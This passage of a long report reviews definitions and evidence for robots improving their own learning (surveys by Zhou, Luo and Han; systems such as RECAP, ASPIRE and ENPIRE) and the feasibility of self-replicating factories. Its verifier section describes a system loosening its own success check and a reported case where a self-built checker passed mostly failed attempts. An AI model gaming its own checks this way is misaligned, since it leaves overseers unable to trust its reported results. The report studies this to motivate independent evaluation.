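Zhou and colleagues then give two definitions. For *physical self-improvement*, the procedure must produce and keep at least one change to the weights or software, and no person may write into the weights, the software or the procedure. The change must be based on the results of the robot's actions, in the real world or in a physics simulator. The final robot must also score higher than the initial one on a test it does not control (J(Θ_K, H_K) > J(Θ₀, H₀), where J is the test score and K the last round). The arm that practised from January to March could meet all these conditions even if its procedure never changed.

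*Physical recursive self-improvement* also requires that the procedure can change its own stages and pass the changes on, and that each new version produces a better robot than the previous version does. For a fair comparison, both versions must start with the same robot, stored experience and budget. Engineers might make two copies of the arm's software in March, improve one with February's procedure and the other with March's, allow each 500 attempts, and compare the results on several tasks. Without the common start, March's procedure might look better only because it started with a better arm.

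The simulator clause lets a robot satisfy both definitions without touching a real mug. The sim-to-real gap would then leave it unclear whether anything had improved on real hardware. Zhou and colleagues record whether the evidence is real or simulated, but separately from the level.

### Six levels

The levels depend on what the robot changes and how far the benefit reaches. Two jobs count as the same task if they need the same skills in the same order. Lifting a mug off a table and lifting it off the top of a cabinet are the same task, but fetching it from inside a closed cabinet is a different one because the arm has to open the door first.

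- **L0:** The robot keeps no change of its own making. It may adjust during an attempt, or it may learn only with people correcting it or labelling its results.
- **L1:** It keeps changes to its weights or software, and gets better at the same task.
- **L2:** It also changes its improvement procedure, with a gain on the same task.
- **L3:** It changes only its weights or software, but the gain extends to other tasks.
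- **L4:** It changes its procedure as well, and the gain extends to other tasks.
- **L5:** It meets L4, and each new procedure beats its predecessor in the matched comparison.

An L2 robot has changed the way it learns and an L3 robot never has, so a higher level does not always mean a robot is closer to recursion. Only L5 meets the definition of physical recursive self-improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found no system that reaches it.

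### Why a changed verifier needs an outside judge

Suppose the arm's verifier accepts a new policy if the camera shows the mug above the table in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The verifier can also test a change to the training stage by running the new training and checking the resulting policies. But it can't test a change to itself this way. If the procedure lowers the threshold to 10, or crops the image so that a tilted mug looks lifted, more policies will pass, and the arm will be improving by the new standard even if it drops more mugs than before.

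Zhou and colleagues therefore place an independent evaluator outside the system. It consists of tasks and a scoring rule that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify. For the arm, this could be a cupboard of unfamiliar mugs and a shelf with a scale under it. Engineers would let the old and new verifiers each choose policies, then compare how well those policies performed on the shelf, regardless of how many each verifier had accepted.

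Luo and colleagues describe a simulated case in which this went wrong. A software agent made a checker to judge whether attempts had succeeded, and saved it for later use. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed, 91% had actually failed. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to show how common such failures are, but they do show that a system's own score can differ greatly from its actual results.

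When engineers add new objects to an outside test, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing, so they have to retest earlier generations or compare all generations on a fixed subset of the objects. If they also keep using the scores to choose between candidates, the system slowly adapts to the hidden test even though it has no access to it.

### From a better policy to a better improver

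Luo and colleagues define each claim by the experiment that would establish it. In their notation, L is a learner, such as the arm's policy, and J(L) is its score in a protected test. P is a learning procedure that covers what experience to collect, how to judge it, which data to train on and how to update the learner. J(P) is the score of the learner that P produces from a standard starting point, L₀, on a fixed budget.

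*Behavioural improvement* means J(L′) > J(L), or simply that the arm picks up more mugs than it did.

A *later-learning benefit* means that something the robot kept helps a later learner. For example, if A is a library of saved recoveries from bad grasps, the benefit means that training with the library gives a better policy than training without it, or J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)).

*Procedure improvement* means J(P′) > J(P). Suppose the arm often lifts a mug by the rim and drops it a moment later, after the scoring rule has awarded the point. A program detects that the mug tilts slightly in the image just before it falls, and rewrites the rule so that a tilting mug scores no points. If a policy trained under the new rule performs better than one trained from the same starting point under the old rule, the procedure has improved.

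Many existing methods get this far. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a system trains on many tasks so that it picks up new ones faster, and some versions learn part of the update rule. But people specify the outer training process that finds the rule, and nothing the system discovers changes that process. So Hod Lipson's machines that get better at "learning how to learn" would not necessarily be improving themselves recursively.

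For recursion, Luo and colleagues look at whatever rewrote the scoring rule. They call this the improver. It takes a record of failures, F, and turns it into a new learning procedure, I(F). Suppose it also keeps notes on its repairs, such as which sign gave the slip away, when the fix worked and whether later policies were better for it. Write I₀ for the improver without these lessons and I₁ for the same improver with them. The first link of recursion, R1, is then

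J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)).

In words, lessons from old repairs must help the improver deal with new failures. The failures in F must be new to it, for example bottles that twist in the gripper. If the notes help only with mugs that tilt, the improver has stored a reusable patch, which is useful but does not meet R1.

The second link, R2, asks whether the better improver can improve itself. Give I₁ some further repair histories and let it revise itself with its lessons available. Call the result I₂. Then repeat the revision from the same I₁ and the same histories, but without the lessons, and call this control C. R2 requires

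J(I₂(F)) > max{J(I₁(F)), J(C(F))}.

The revised improver has to beat the version it came from, which rules out a revision that changes nothing. It also has to beat the control, to show that the lessons made the difference.

If the policies that result from I₀, I₁, C and I₂ succeed in 60%, 70%, 74% and 78% of attempts, respectively, both links hold. If the policy from C had also succeeded in 78% of attempts, the self-revision would still have helped, but what the improver had learned from earlier repairs would have added nothing to it.

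### The two-round test

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that follows directly from the two inequalities. In the first round, researchers give I₀ and I₁ the same new failures, tools, objectives and budget. Each improver produces a learning procedure, which the researchers use to train a policy from the same starting point. They then test both policies under a scoring rule that neither improver can alter. In the second round, I₁ revises itself with and without its lessons, and the researchers put I₂ and C through the same process.

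The comparison has to hold everything constant except the lessons. If I₁ also ran on a newer language model or had more robot time, a higher score would be weak evidence of recursion. The test must use failures that appear neither in the notes nor in the histories used for the self-revision.

If the lessons are stored in a file of notes or in separate code, researchers can easily withhold them by restoring an earlier copy. This is much harder if training has worked the lessons into the improver's weights, because restoring the earlier weights would also restore the earlier improver, and I₂ and C would no longer have the same parent. Researchers could still test R1, but Luo and colleagues say that R2 would need a different control, which they do not supply. The full test is therefore better suited to robots whose improver keeps written records than to robots that learn how to improve by adjusting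 a network.

A simpler control is to use the original improver throughout one run and compare the outcome with a run in which the improver changes. This can show that changing the improver helped, but not which lessons were responsible.

The experiment mainly requires robot time. If researchers screen the candidate procedures in simulation and keep only the best from each improver, they have four policies left to train on hardware, one each for I₀, I₁, I₂ and C. An earlier study called FIERCE used 300 practice attempts per policy on each real task, so Luo and colleagues estimate about 1,200 attempts for a single run of the experiment. The estimate excludes testing the finished policies, resetting the scene and repeating the experiment with other kinds of failure.

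At two minutes an attempt, as in the mug calculation, training would take 40 robot-hours. Testing could take longer, since telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one would take another 57 robot-hours, again at about 430 trials per policy. Training results also vary by chance, so both training and testing would need to be repeated several times. The total would still be only hundreds of robot-hours, which a laboratory with a few arms could manage.

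### A simpler scale

Han and colleagues divide the robot into a learner, which acts, and an improver, which selects experience, constructs feedback and updates the learner. Their "improver" is therefore roughly what Luo and colleagues call the learning procedure, one step lower than the improver in R1 and R2. They use four levels:

- **L0:** The robot adapts during an attempt and loses the change when it resets.
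- **L1:** It keeps an improvement that helps in later, separate attempts.
- **L2:** It changes part of its improvement procedure and uses the change in later learning.
- **L3:** The changed procedure leads to larger gains than the old one, from the same starting learners, with matched resources and independent tests.

A robot arm that shifts its grip when it senses a mug slipping, but doesn't retain the change for the next mug, is at L0. If it retains the better grip, it is at L1. If it detects that it has hardly any recordings of slipping, starts collecting more and keeps doing so, it is at L2, whether or not the extra recordings help. It is at L3 only if there is evidence that they help.

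For L3, Han and colleagues measure the gain G that a procedure produces, which is the learner's score afterwards minus its score before. The quantity of interest is the average difference between the new procedure φ′ and the old one φ:

ΔG = average of G(φ′) − G(φ)

If the old procedure takes arms from 60% to 70% and the new one takes them from 60% to 75%, ΔG is 5 percentage points. ΔG can also be positive when both procedures make the arms worse. If the old one takes them from 60% to 50% and the new one takes them from 60% to 55%, ΔG is again 5 points. Han and colleagues therefore also require a positive gain under the new procedure for an improvement to count as beneficial.

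They also separate how a procedure uses experience from how it collects it. In one version of the test, both procedures receive the same recordings of mug attempts, so any difference in results comes from how they use the recordings. In the other, each procedure chooses its own attempts within the same limits. A procedure whose main strength is choosing which mugs to practise on would show no advantage in the first version but might do much better in the second.

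### Where the three accounts disagree

| | Zhou and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recursion requires | A procedure that changes itself, with each version better than the last | An improver that learns from its repairs and uses the lessons to revise itself | A procedure change that the robot makes, keeps and uses; L3 adds proof of benefit |
| Main comparison | New procedure against its predecessor, across tasks | Improver with and without its lessons, on new failures | New procedure against the old one, from shared starting learners |
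| People correct the robot as it learns | L0 | Allowed | Allowed, but noted separately |
| Fixed recipe, with gains that carry over to other tasks | L3 | Better behaviour | L1 |
| RECAP | L0 | Better behaviour | L1 |

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a robot policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from human experts. The robot keeps what it learns, so it fits L1 on Han and colleagues' scale. Zhou and colleagues want the levels to credit only what a robot does unaided, so their rule would put it at L0, because the changes it keeps depend partly on human corrections. Han and colleagues record human help separately, so they can say that a robot learns well but needs a lot of help.

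The label "L3" can mislead anyone comparing results, because two scales define it differently. For Han and colleagues, it is the top level and means that a robot has demonstrably improved its way of learning, but a robot can reach L3 on Zhou and colleagues' scale without having changed how it learns.

Researchers disagree more deeply about systems like Eureka, in which a language model writes a scoring rule and then rewrites it based on how well simulated robots learn under it. Han and colleagues accept this as a local form of recursion if later training uses the revised rule, even though the language model stays the same. Luo and colleagues count it only as procedure improvement, because the model's knowledge does not change.

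The stricter reading is more relevant to a singularity, because a runaway process requires an improver that gets better at making improvements. An unchanged language model may find a series of better and better scoring rules, but its ability to find them stays the same.

### Bodies, speed and control

All of this concerns the learning loop. Luo and colleagues exclude robots that design or rebuild their own bodies, and consider hardware only when it wears out or when a replacement makes an old skill useless. The state in Zhou and colleagues' definition has four parts, none of which is a body. Han and colleagues discuss programs that search for better body designs, but they distinguish simulated designs from machines that have been built. Robot arms that only built copies of themselves would therefore stay at L0, however many there were.

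Recursion in this sense doesn't imply acceleration either. Suppose an arm's average success over several tasks goes from 50% to 70%, then to 80%, then to 85%. The first round's procedure would have reached only 78% in the second round, and the second round's procedure would have reached only 84% in the third. Each new procedure does better than the one before it, as L5 requires, but each gain is half the previous one. If that continued, the arm would never pass 90%. The inequalities require only that each difference be positive, whereas an explosion depends on how large the differences are, just as software progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. Luo and colleagues say explicitly that performance need not grow at an accelerating rate.

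The definitions also don't require people to lose control. Zhou and colleagues don't let the procedure change the safety rules, and they separate the decision to let a robot operate from the decision to keep an update. Luo and colleagues' test allows people to set the goals and guard the safety limits throughout. The experiments themselves require considerable control, because researchers have to copy the system, withhold some of what it has learned and restart it from an earlier state, and they could not run the two-round test on a robot that prevented this.

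## How far do robots improve their own learning today?

Robots now get better at real tasks by practising them, and in a few systems a language model also changes part of how they practise. There is much stronger evidence that robots are getting better at tasks than that they are getting better at learning.

### Two early systems

Luo and colleagues recount that by 2016 robots had learned to grasp from tens of thousands of their own attempts. RoboCat, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, also learned from its own practice, with both simulated and real arms. People demonstrated a new task, and engineers trained a specialised copy of a general policy on the demonstrations. The copy then practised on its own, and its attempts went into the training data for the next general policy. People had designed every step of this cycle, and the steps stayed the same from one generation to the next.

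In Eureka (2024), a language model changed one of the steps by repeatedly rewriting the scoring rule for simulated robots. People still set the standard the simulator used to measure success. Xiao, Xie and colleagues note in *ENPIRE* (2026) that Eureka relies on thousands of simulated attempts a minute. A real arm that takes two minutes to try to pick up a mug makes 30 attempts an hour. Eureka therefore showed that a machine could usefully revise part of a training procedure, but only where attempts took very little time.

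### Learning from practice

RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method, brought practice to longer jobs on real robots, including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a cycle with three steps:

1. The robot attempts the job. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
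2. A second network learns to predict from the camera images how much longer the robot will need to finish.
3. Training labels each recorded movement as better or worse than expected, depending roughly on whether it brought the end of the job closer than the network had predicted. The policy learns from all the movements, with their labels attached.

When the robot goes back to work, the software includes the "better" label in its instructions, so the policy produces the kind of movement that previously received that label. Failures are useful too, because they provide examples of what "worse" means.

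On espresso and mixed laundry, practice more than doubled the jobs the robots completed per hour and roughly halved their failures. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and their output per hour rose by about 50%. For boxes, the robots made 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Their output per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so more practice did not bring steady improvement.

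The trained robots were reliable enough to make espresso for 13 hours straight. But people still had to label attempts, correct mistakes and put things back, and Amin and colleagues say the system is not fully autonomous. The robots' experience accumulated over the rounds of training, but the learning method stayed the same, and each round restarted from the same general policy to keep the policy from drifting.

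In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour and colleagues reduced the need for a human to judge a robot's attempts. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), they used a network's prediction of how many steps remained to build both the reward and the success detector. The robot earns a reward when the predicted number falls, which indicates progress. When the number gets close to zero, the software counts the attempt as a success. A fleet of real robots could then practise with limited human supervision, but their learning depended on accurate predictions. If the network predicts that a mug is nearly on the shelf when it is about to fall, training will reinforce the movements that drop it.

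In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a fleet of 16 two-armed robots improve one shared policy while they worked. The eight tasks included restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails, and the longest took three to five minutes. The policy started from data people had collected. The robots then pooled their own attempts, and the training software regularly sent them all an updated policy. People could still intervene. After a few hours of practice, the policy succeeded in 95% of attempts on average, with the largest gains on the long tasks.

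Wang and colleagues' software predicts the range of outcomes a movement can have, so the policy can learn from rare successes. Suppose a certain way of tilting the teapot usually spills the tea but occasionally fills the cup perfectly. Software that predicted only the average outcome would rate this movement as a failure.

Wang and colleagues hope that this will reinforce itself, with more robots gathering more experience, improving the policy and making the robots more useful. Learning could then speed up as the fleet grows. But the cycle does not change how much the policy learns from each attempt, and a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time has little left to gain on the same eight tasks.

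*Learning from Fleet Experience* extends the approach to fleets of up to 96 robots without further expert demonstrations. Each robot practises for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collects more experience. This is a sensible test of what adding robots would achieve in practice, but it can't separate the benefit of having more robots from the benefit of having more data.

### How useful is data that robots collect themselves?

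Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues are much less optimistic in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024). They tested methods that begin with human demonstrations, let the robot practise, and then train the policy to imitate data from that practice. Across seven simulated and real tasks, the robots' own data improved performance by around 10%, while collecting more human demonstrations often helped considerably more. Luo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that gains level off and sometimes reverse.

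The result is compatible with RECAP. Mirchandani and colleagues studied imitation, in which a robot mostly learns to repeat what it already does. With RECAP, a robot also learns which movements made an attempt slow or unsuccessful. The T-shirt experiment suggests that this helps even without corrections, although much of the gain was in speed because those robots already succeeded nearly every time before they practised.

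Practice is expensive in both approaches. *Physical AI*, drawing on the same study, lists the equipment around the robot, reliable resets, success detection and stable conditions as major expenses. If an hour of human demonstration teaches a robot more than a day of its own practice, then the number of available people will limit how quickly it improves. A runaway learning loop would be possible only if robots learned more from their own practice than from human demonstrations.

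### Saving lessons for later

In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the robot's learning is stored as written advice and short pieces of code. A language model writes a program that controls the robot by calling ready-made functions for finding objects, planning movements and grasping. *ASPIRE* records the inputs and outputs of every call, along with camera images, so that the model can work out which step failed.

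In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It could see the radio but never reached it. The records showed that the program kept sending the robot to positions within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner rejected because of the risk of a collision. The model then wrote a routine that tried approaching from other angles, and this worked. A fresh copy of the model has to repeat the success independently before such a lesson is added to the shared library.

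The library helped with unfamiliar tasks. After 90 simulated practice tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of attempts at longer tasks it had never practised, compared with 4% for an earlier system. Its success rate also rose as more practice tasks contributed to the library.

Lu and colleagues then gave three of the simulated lessons to a model that was programming a real two-armed robot with a different body. For each task, they compared its work with and without the lesson, and counted the tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) that it used while finding a program that worked:

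| Task | Successes without lesson | Successes with lesson | Tokens without lesson | Tokens with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

These results support what Luo and colleagues call a later-learning benefit, because lessons from earlier practice made it easier to program a new robot. However, the researchers chose the relevant lesson for each task. With a large library, the model would have to find the right lesson itself, and a misleading one could make programming harder overall.

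A second experiment is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra used the two-armed robot to solve a Rubik's Cube, writing down lessons as it went. A person gave it initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes and three completed turns of a face. The second solved the cube in 39 minutes with five turns, and the third in 77 minutes with 25. The average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to about 8 and then to about 3.

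But those averages include the time spent studying the cube and recovering from mistakes, and a longer solution spreads this time over more turns. Suppose each attempt takes a fixed *a* minutes plus *b* minutes per turn. The two successful attempts give

*a* + 5*b* = 39 and *a* + 25*b* = 77,

so *b* is 1.9 and *a* is about 29. The same robot, with 29 minutes of overhead and just under two minutes per turn, could have produced both results without getting any better between them. The robot may well have improved, especially after its failed first attempt. To measure by how much, researchers would need cubes that take the same number of turns, and some attempts without the saved lessons.

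### Rewriting the training code

ENPIRE automates more of a robot-learning engineer's work than the other systems do. Its coding agents, language models that write and run programs, can change how a real robot's policy learns. Xiao and colleagues divide the work into two stages.

In the first, people and agents prepare the workbench. A person supplies a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and specifies how accurate and fast the success check must be. The agents write one program that performs the check and another that puts the objects back. To check whether a pin has gone into a 4-millimetre hole, for example, the program combines the camera view, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. People assess both programs and have the agents revise them, and from then on the agents can use the programs but can't change them.

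In the second stage, the agents improve the policy without human help. An agent reads research papers, proposes a change to the training code, trains a policy, tests it on the robot and studies the recordings. The agent can have the policy copy demonstrations, practise for a reward, follow rules written as code, or combine these methods. When several robots work in parallel, each has its own agent. The agents share code, so one can adopt a change that worked for another.

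On the pin task, a team of agents explored more than 70 ideas, a few of which produced most of the progress. The most useful one, keeping the policy close to the human demonstrations while it practised for a reward, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes added about one point each. By then the success rate was approaching 100%, so we can't tell whether the gains shrank because the agents were running out of good ideas or only because there was little left to improve.

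Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on several difficult real tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into place and cutting a zip tie. They count a trial as a success if the robot manages the task within eight retries, so the figure is not comparable with a 99% success rate on the first try. A robot with an independent 40% chance of success on each try would succeed within nine tries about 99% of the time, because 1 − 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.99. Real retries are not independent, since the robot can respond to what went wrong, and recovering from a mistake is a useful skill.

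All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested learned to push the block in simulation, but two failed on real hardware. Friction and the block's movement varied between attempts and between robots, which made it harder for an agent to tell whether a change had helped or the result was luck.

### What eight robots bought

Using eight robots instead of one cut ENPIRE's time on the block-pushing task Push-T from about five hours to two, and on pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as much equipment therefore made the process roughly 2.5 times as fast on Push-T and a little over twice as fast on pin insertion.

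Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives an idea of where this might lead. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* robots divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

A speed-up of 2.5 with eight robots implies that *s* is about 0.31. Even an unlimited number of robots would then be only 1/0.31, or about 3.2, times as fast as one, and Push-T would still take an hour and a half. This estimate is rough because it uses two approximate times, but it suggests that adding robots would soon stop helping unless the agents also coordinated better, which could reduce *s*.

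Robots in larger teams spent more time idle, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to agents summarising one another's work instead of running experiments. The team's rate of token use grew roughly in proportion to its size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. As teams grew, the total tokens needed to reach a successful policy rose much faster than the time fell. A laboratory could get a successful policy sooner by paying for more robots and computing, but each policy would cost more.

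After the pin experiments, Xiao and colleagues asked the agents to summarize what they had learned. The researchers then gave the summary to agents starting a new task, inserting a graphics card into its slot, and those agents reached a high success rate. This is close to Luo and colleagues' first link of recursion, but establishing that link would require a matched comparison with agents that did not have the summary.

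### General AI models as robot engineers

ASPIRE and ENPIRE rely on general-purpose language models, so their progress depends partly on how well such models can do robotics work. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers who were not robotics experts formed two teams to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude could not do the work alone, because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

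*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which a newer version of Claude, Opus 4.7, worked without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, approved commands and allowed the model to move on to each new task. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361 minutes.

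It still could not fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to get it there. The original teams had not managed to program this step either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did.

These were only three trials, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The tasks were mostly connecting sensors and writing software, and Ilie and colleagues note that none required the model to develop low-level control of the robot's movements. The results are good evidence that language models can quickly do some of the engineering around a robot, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can make it handle objects skilfully. Nor did the trials demonstrate self-improvement, since the robot dog did not learn from one to the next.

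Lu and colleagues tested the language model's effect more directly by changing only the model in ASPIRE. On one set of simulated tasks, the success rate was 15% with the weakest model, 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. ASPIRE's search through alternative programs had added up to 34 percentage points to average scores with Opus 4.6, but it added at most two with the stronger models on the main simulated tasks.

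The system that writes and repairs robot programs is therefore improving quickly because AI companies trained better models, not because of anything the robots do. ASPIRE leaves the models' weights unchanged. Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress with the robot dog to general improvements in the model rather than a concerted effort on robotics. This evidence fits the first reading of a robotics singularity better than the second, since the gains come from AI development and reach robots afterwards.

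### When one gain leads to another

Luo and colleagues argue that a gain carries forward only under four conditions. The first is that feedback must address what the robot still has to learn, which more recordings of easy grasps would not do. ASPIRE improved substantially with better feedback. Its success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 14% to 62% when Lu and colleagues added the detailed records of each step and the means to test repairs.

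The robot must also be able to use what it learns. A network might learn to predict when a mug will slip, but this doesn't help if the controller cannot adjust its grip strength. ASPIRE is similarly limited because its programs can use only the functions that people provide. If a task needs another kind of movement or sensor, the model must find an awkward workaround or someone must add a new function.

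Third, the gain has to last when the robot or its work changes. A correction for a worn gripper may do harm once someone replaces the gripper. General advice, such as trying another angle, is more likely to remain useful, and some of ASPIRE's lessons did remain useful on a different robot. But ASPIRE checks each lesson only when adding it to the library, so an old lesson can become misleading without anyone noticing.

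Finally, practice has to remain safe and affordable. ENPIRE limits the force of each gripper, so a badly aimed pin usually causes a harmless stall instead of breaking something. This lets the robots practise unsupervised. Even then, *Physical AI* warns that a frozen sensor or failed reset can leave a system collecting worthless data long after the robot has stopped working properly.

A runaway process would have to meet all four conditions over many rounds, and the published experiments are short. RECAP's repeated-practice experiments covered two rounds, and the Rubik's Cube experiment covered three attempts. They show that robots can improve several times, but give little evidence of what would happen after twenty rounds, once the easy mistakes were gone and the grippers had worn down.

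### The missing comparison

Luo and colleagues conclude that physical studies provide evidence of robots improving their behaviour, their later learning and their learning procedures. Some systems also change the knowledge or tools of the part that makes the improvements. But none of the physical studies they reviewed has isolated a gain that came from recursion. Zhou and colleagues used a different definition and also found no system that met it. The two surveys cover some of the same research, so their findings are not fully independent.

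These findings count against any claim that robots have already been shown to improve recursively, but they do not show that robots can't do so. To show that, researchers would need to run matched comparisons and repeatedly find that a robot's past improvements did not help it make new ones. The surveys report that such comparisons are missing.

The surveys also cannot rule out unpublished work at companies, and Luo and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from robots that handle objects. Han and colleagues point out that recursive self-improvement can appear in software before anyone has convincingly tested it on physical machines.

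Robot time is probably not the main reason the comparison is missing. Physical Intelligence used 1,920 attempts over two rounds to improve at assembling boxes, more than the roughly 1,200 that Luo and colleagues' two-round test would need for training. But the company was testing whether the robots got better at the job, which is what matters to a factory, and it didn't need to find out whether they had also become better at learning.

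## Can machines design and build better machines?

A robot that learns better still has the body its makers gave it. In the manufacturing loop, robots have to build other robots, and the loop can speed up only if the designs also improve. Computers can now design a simple walking robot in under a minute, but automated building is much less advanced. The few robots that have assembled copies of themselves all used parts made by people.

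### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists common objections to self-reproducing machines. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. An assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a full description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end.

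John von Neumann found an answer to both objections in the 1940s. His machine has four parts:

- The **constructor** reads a description and builds whatever it describes from a supply of parts.
- The **copier** duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The **controller** runs the constructor and copier in the right order.
- The **description**, which von Neumann imagined as a tape, lists how to build the constructor, copier and controller.

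The controller begins reproduction by having the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the instructions on the tape. The new machine cannot yet reproduce because it has no tape. The controller therefore has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on.

The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. This stops the endless regress, because the tape does not have to describe itself. The copier can duplicate it mark by mark without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next cell.

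The arrangement also removes the limit on complexity. In von Neumann's formal design the constructor is universal, which means that it can build any machine that the available kinds of part allow. Call the constructor, copier and controller A, B and C, and suppose somebody adds instructions to the tape for an extra component F, such as a second gripper. The machine then produces a different machine:

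A + B + C + tape(A, B, C, F) → A + B + C + F + tape(A, B, C, F)

The offspring has a gripper that its parent lacked. It also carries the longer tape, so its own offspring will have the gripper too. A machine can therefore build one more complex than itself if it has the instructions.

Von Neumann's design does not explain where better instructions would come from. Copying errors might supply them, as mutations do in living things, if the machines that worked badly died out. But Freitas and Gilbreath note that he said little about whether a line of machines could improve over generations.

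He also gave his machine very easy surroundings. His proof concerns an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and "building" means changing the states of empty squares. He described a physical version only informally. That machine moves around in a "sea" of freely available, ready-made parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't.

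In an absurdly extreme example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot could reproduce very easily because it would only have to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. So a claim that a machine has copied itself means little unless we know what it started with.

### A factory for the Moon

The NASA team spent ten weeks in 1980 designing a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and use only soil and sunlight to make everything needed for a second factory. Mining robots would dig up the soil, and chemical plants would separate it into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a roof of solar cells.

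The team chose the 100 tons as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon. Their estimates for the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons, including 15 to 76 tons for the chemical plants. That range includes 100 tons but is too wide to confirm it. A more recent proposal, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), would launch only 10 tonnes and let the seed grow to 100 tonnes before it reproduced.

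The one-year replication time is also an assumption. Freitas and Gilbreath call it a "strawman", and the team sized the machinery to meet it instead of working out how long replication would take. Each working year is two calendar years in their growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness about half the time. Unpacking would take up the seed's first working year, so even on these assumptions the second factory would be ready four calendar years after the landing.

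The team's most useful idea was closure, the share of a self-reproducing system's parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. A factory that made all its own parts but took orders from controllers on Earth would still depend on people for information.

The closure figure of 90 to 96% that Freitas and Gilbreath give comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing plants that did not reproduce themselves, and does not describe the lunar factory. In those studies, Earth would supply the remaining 4 to 10%, sometimes called "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are light but difficult to make.

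The team calculated whether lunar soil contains enough of the chemical elements their own factory would need. Their design used 18 elements, and it could get all of them by processing 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. For a list of 84 elements based on what American industry consumes, full closure took almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. With any of the lists they tried, however, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90% closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who present the same design, conclude that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth may be cheaper.

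That calculation covers materials only. Soil may contain all the iron and chromium that a ball bearing needs, but the factory still has to have a machine that can grind the balls. That machine has parts of its own, some of which need further machines to make them. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list of parts may or may not come to an end. If each part on it requires, on average, *m* new kinds of part for the machinery that makes it, a factory that begins with *P* kinds of part ends up needing

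*P*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *P*/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is less than 1. A factory with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in the end if *m* were 0.5, and 10,000 if it were 0.9. If *m* were 1 or more, the list would never end.

The list of machines needed to make other machines does end for industry as a whole, because the world's factories already make all the machines they use. But people run those factories, and the whole economy would be a lot to copy. Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats closure as the most critical issue for self-replication, and requires it to be close to 100% for matter, energy and information. A self-replicating factory would have to make every component and every tool for making the components.

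### Why 96% is not nearly enough

A factory with 96% closure sounds almost self-sufficient, but the missing 4% can stop its growth completely.

Suppose each robot weighs 100 kilograms. Robots make 96 kilograms of it, and outside industry supplies the other 4 in the form of chips and bearings. The suppliers deliver 4,000 kilograms of these parts a year and cannot increase that. This is enough for 1,000 robots a year, which together weigh 100,000 kilograms, or 25 times what the suppliers deliver. In general, if *s* is the outside supply and *c* the closure,

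maximum output = *s*/(1 − *c*).

If ten robots, and all the robots they build, can each build one more robot a year, their number doubles annually and reaches 1,280 after seven years. In the eighth year they could build another 1,280, but if there are only enough parts for 1,000 a year, output stays at 1,000 however many robots are available to do the work. If each robot lasts ten years, the population levels off at 10,000, when as many robots wear out each year as are built.

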